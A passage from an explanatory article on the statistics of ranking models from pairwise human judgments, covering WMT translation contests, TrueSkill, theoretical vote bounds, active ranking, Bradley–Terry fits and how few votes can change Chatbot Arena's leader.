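| 50,000 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 0.9% | 2.1% |

The bootstrap ranges are much narrower and still miss the true rank less than 5% of the time. When 10,000 judgments cover 105 pairs, a test on one pair uses only that pair's votes, about 95, while each system's average uses about 1,300.

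In the real 2012 contest, 22,000 judgments divided 13 English–Czech systems into six groups whose rank ranges didn't overlap. For French–English, 13,000 judgments on 15 systems separated only the lowest-ranked system from the rest.

### How often the order is wrong

Nobody knows the true order of the systems in a real contest, so Koehn also used simulations to measure errors in the ranking. He gave each of 15 systems an average quality between 0 and 10 and varied the quality of individual translations around that average by an amount chosen to match the 2012 data. Each simulated judge ranked five translations, as at WMT, but without ties. He ran 10,000 simulated contests and counted how many pairs of systems each method put in the wrong order.

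With 10,000 votes, the average win rate misordered 13.1% of pairs and the pooled win rate 13.2%. With 50,000, both misordered 6.4%. The two methods did about equally well because the simulation chose systems uniformly at random, so every pair had roughly the same number of votes. The simulation therefore doesn't test how uneven matchmaking affects them.

A third method did worse, misordering 17.6% of pairs at 10,000 judgments. It chooses the order that contradicts the fewest votes, which amounts to the Kemeny–Young rule. Lopez proposed it in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order* (2012), objecting that pooled scores compare systems on different sentences, with different opponents and different judges. In 25 WMT contests, he added up the winner's margin in every pair that a ranking put in the wrong order. The total was 396 votes with his method and 979 with the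 pooled win rate without ties.

However, Lopez's method is designed to make this total as small as possible, and many of the majorities it follows may be due to chance. In one contest, the system LIUM beat the highly ranked ONLINEB by a single vote. Koehn could check rankings against a true order in his simulation, where the method that followed the votes most closely made the most mistakes. But he assumed that each system has a single level of quality, which rules out genuine cycles and so favors averaging. Sixteen of Lopez's 25 contests contained cycles, though some of these were probably due to chance.

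#### How many judgments a contest needs

Koehn also estimated how many judgments would make a given share of pairs significantly different when each pair is tested separately. These are his figures for the same variation in quality as in the simulation:

| Systems | 50% of pairs | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 16,000 | 40,000 | 150,000 |
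| 15 | 12,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 350,000 |

He is more optimistic in his text, where he writes that 13,000 judgments on 15 systems were enough to tell about 70% of pairs apart and that 40,000 would be enough for 80%. He seems to have read one column too far to the right.

The last pairs of systems to be separated need many votes because they are so closely matched. With 15 systems, 12,000 votes give each pair about 114, enough to distinguish a win rate of about 59% from 50%. With 350,000 votes, each pair gets about 3,300, enough to distinguish a win rate just under 52% from 50%.

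### Predicting new votes

Sakaguchi and colleagues tested how well the average win rate and TrueSkill predict judgments that they haven't used. They fitted each method to part of the data from the 2013 translation contest, then had it predict a win, a loss or a tie for other comparisons:

| Comparisons used for fitting | Average win rate | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 46.5% correct | 47.9% correct |
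| 1,600 | 47.9% | 49.3% |
| 6,400 | 48.7% | 49.5% |

Both methods use only the identities of the two systems being compared, so they make the same prediction for a given pair on every sentence. The highest accuracy they could reach was 52.5%, by always predicting the most common result for each pair. The limit is this low because the better system often produces the worse translation and because there are three possible results.

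With 6,400 comparisons, TrueSkill got eight more predictions right in every thousand, about a fifth of the distance to the ceiling. When Sakaguchi and colleagues fitted both methods only to researchers' judgments, excluding those of paid online workers, the scores were 49.7% and 49.5%. So with several thousand comparisons, the choice of method hardly affects predictions of this kind. The test is also coarse, because a method that gives a system a 55% chance of winning will often make the same prediction as one that gives it 90%.

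Part of TrueSkill's advantage came from better data, because the algorithm selected its own comparisons while the average win rate was calculated from a random sample. The early selections covered all pairs fairly evenly, and the later ones were mostly close matches.

This could reduce the number of judgments a contest needs. TrueSkill divided the 13 systems into distinct groups using 25,000 French–English comparisons, while WMT had used 80,000 and found eight groups. Sakaguchi and colleagues don't say that TrueSkill found as many, so the reduction may be less than two-thirds. An organizer publishing average win rates couldn't cut votes in quite the same way, because a pair with a predictable winner counts as much in the average as a close one.

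### How large a gap has to be

Statisticians have also worked out how many votes are enough to find the best models. Shah and Wainwright (2018), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied the simplest method, counting each competitor's wins. They assumed that votes are independent, that each vote has a winner, and that every pair is equally likely to be compared. They made no assumption about each pair's win rate, so A could usually beat B, B usually beat C, and C usually beat A.

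Suppose a leaderboard has M models and an average of *v* votes per pair, and we want to know which models belong in the top ten. What matters is the gap between the true averages of the tenth and eleventh models. (Shah and Wainwright include a 50% match against itself in each average, which makes little difference on a long list.) Counting wins will almost certainly find the right ten if this gap is at least

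8 × √(ln M / (M × v))

If the gap is less than 1/7 of the same square root, every method fails at least one time in seven for some win rates, even if the votes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

With 50 models and 100 votes per pair, the two limits are 22 points and 0.4 points. Allowing an error chance of up to 0.04% lowers the first limit to 11 points. These limits are worst-case guarantees, and the standard error is a better practical guide. With the same number of votes, the difference between the average win rates of two evenly matched models has a standard error of about one point, so a two-point lead would be significant.

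Shah and Wainwright call the method optimal up to constant factors because both limits shrink at the same rate as votes accumulate. But the constants differ by a factor of 56, and the number of votes needed grows with the square of the constant, so the proof does not rule out a method that needs far fewer votes. *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (2022) narrows the difference between the limits and extends the analysis to judges who rank several items at once, as WMT's judges did.

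Ranking every model correctly is much harder than finding the top ten. The averages of 50 models all lie between 0% and 100%, so neighbors in the ranking are at most about two points apart on average, and every one of those gaps has to be large enough to detect.

#### Tests against a Bradley–Terry method

Shah and Wainwright compared counting with Spectral MLE, an algorithm designed for Bradley–Terry data, on simulated contests between 500 items. When the gap met their condition, counting always found the top 125. Spectral MLE did too when the data followed Bradley–Terry or the similar Thurstone model, but it often failed on other data, such as votes from two groups with opposite preferences.

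Every pair in these simulations had the same number of comparisons, so an exact Bradley–Terry fit would have ranked the items by number of wins. The failures must have come from how Spectral MLE approximates the fit, so they aren't a reason to avoid ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings.

However, counting wins often chose the wrong winner in another simulation, where the best item met mostly strong opponents and the second-best met mostly weak ones. The pooled win rate shares this weakness, but the average win rate does not.

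#### Choosing which models get more votes

*Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that saves votes without distorting the average. In each round, it compares every undecided model with an opponent drawn at random from all the others. It stops collecting votes for a model once the model's confidence interval places it clearly inside or outside the top ten. Close cases get more votes, but their opponents are still random, so a model's share of wins remains a fair estimate of its average.

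Placing a model above or below the cutoff takes a number of votes roughly inversely proportional to the square of its distance from the cutoff. If 50 models have evenly spaced averages, finding the top ten by giving each model only the votes required takes about a sixteenth as many votes as giving every model the same number, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Heckel and colleagues also proved that knowing the votes follow Bradley–Terry reduces the number of votes needed by at most a logarithmic factor, as long as no win rate is close to 0% or 100%. If the better model always wins, the reduction can be much larger, because a site can sort the models and skip most pairs.

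### What a rating model adds

Bradley–Terry ratings can make averages more precise by using votes on one pair to improve the estimate for another. The gain depends on how many votes each pair has. If every pair has the same number, the averages don't become more precise, because the fitted averages equal the simple ones, but the fit can still improve estimates for individual pairs.

When some pairs of models have many more votes than others, calculating the average from fitted Bradley–Terry ratings makes it more precise, provided voters follow that model. If they did in the four-model table, and the fit weighted every vote equally, the standard error of X's average would be about 1.7 points instead of 2.0. The direct average would need roughly half again as many votes to improve that much. It relies on 100 votes for X's win rate against Y, while the fit also uses S's results against Y and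 the 900 votes between X and S. If voters don't follow Bradley–Terry, the fitted average may be wrong by more than it gains in precision.

Bradley–Terry's advantage is greatest when votes are very scarce. In simulations by Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*), a version of Bradley–Terry generally recovered the true order more accurately than a method that estimates each pair separately. Replacing 30% of the results with random choices had little effect at moderate noise levels. Random votes would also preserve the order of the true average win rates, since they would move every pair's win rate 30% of the way toward 50%. But the gaps between models would shrink, and detecting them would take about twice as many votes.

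Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items and measured how closely the scores from several methods matched the items' true values. With about 550 randomly chosen comparisons, Bradley–Terry did better than counting wins. Each item met only about 11 of its 99 possible opponents, so its win count depended heavily on which opponents it met.

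The result was different when every item met every other once, which takes 4,950 comparisons. Win counts then correlated at about 0.96 with the true values, and Bradley–Terry with random pairs needed around 20,000 comparisons to match that. The advantage probably came from the even schedule. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos didn't test Bradley–Terry on the same round-robin data, but it should have given the same order as counting wins, apart from the treatment of ties.

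For most budgets below 15,000 comparisons, the best method tested was a variant of the Swiss system used in chess tournaments, in which competitors meet opponents with similar results. Instead of using random pairs or a round-robin, it paired items whose matches were hardest to predict, and it scored them with a rating. A simple average of these results would be misleading, because the best items would mostly have faced other good ones.

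### Leads that depend on a few votes

Even on a leaderboard with tens of thousands of votes, a few can decide which model comes first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' Bradley–Terry ratings. They then recalculated the ratings without the most influential votes to confirm the result.

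In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two was enough to change the top-ranked model. The top two models were both preview versions of GPT-4, and the two removed votes were losses by the runner-up to much weaker models, Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Changing the top-ranked model on MT-bench required removing 92 of 3,355 expert votes.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, used a related method on the same Arena data and changed the leader by removing five votes or reversing three. Neither search is certain to find the fewest votes needed. Across several datasets, lifting a lower-ranked model's whole confidence interval above that of the model just ahead took about 13 times as many changes on average.

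These votes were chosen for their effect. When Huang and colleagues instead removed a random 1% of the Arena votes, about 575, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. A bootstrap interval measures how much results vary with this kind of random change, so it can't rule out that a few particular votes decide the order.

Even a statistically significant lead can depend on a small share of the votes. If one model wins 5,100 of 10,000 votes against another, its lead is significant at the 5% level, but reversing 101 votes, or about 1%, would put it behind. With a million votes, a lead of 501,000 to 499,000 is equally significant, and reversing 1,001 votes, or about 0.1%, would put the leader behind. The fact that a small percentage of votes could reverse a ranking is therefore not in itself evidence that the ranking is wrong, but it is more of a concern if someone is trying to manipulate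 the results.

Huang and colleagues tested only Bradley–Terry rankings, but average win rates can be just as fragile. In the four-model table, S takes first place from X if we remove three of S's 12 losses to W. This raises S's win rate against W from 88% to 90.7% and its average to 65.2%. As in the Arena data, the most influential votes are a strong model's rare losses to a weak one. If a model has win rate p over n votes against an opponent, removing one loss raises that win rate by p/(n − 1), which is largest when the model usually wins and the pair has few votes.

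The Arena data cover 64 models and 2,016 possible pairs, with an average of about 29 votes per pair, including ties. If a pair has only one decisive vote, reversing it would move both models' direct averages by 1.6 percentage points. A Bradley–Terry fit that weights every vote equally would give that vote much less influence. With so few votes per pair, the average win rate could therefore be even more sensitive to single votes than the ratings that Huang and colleagues tested.
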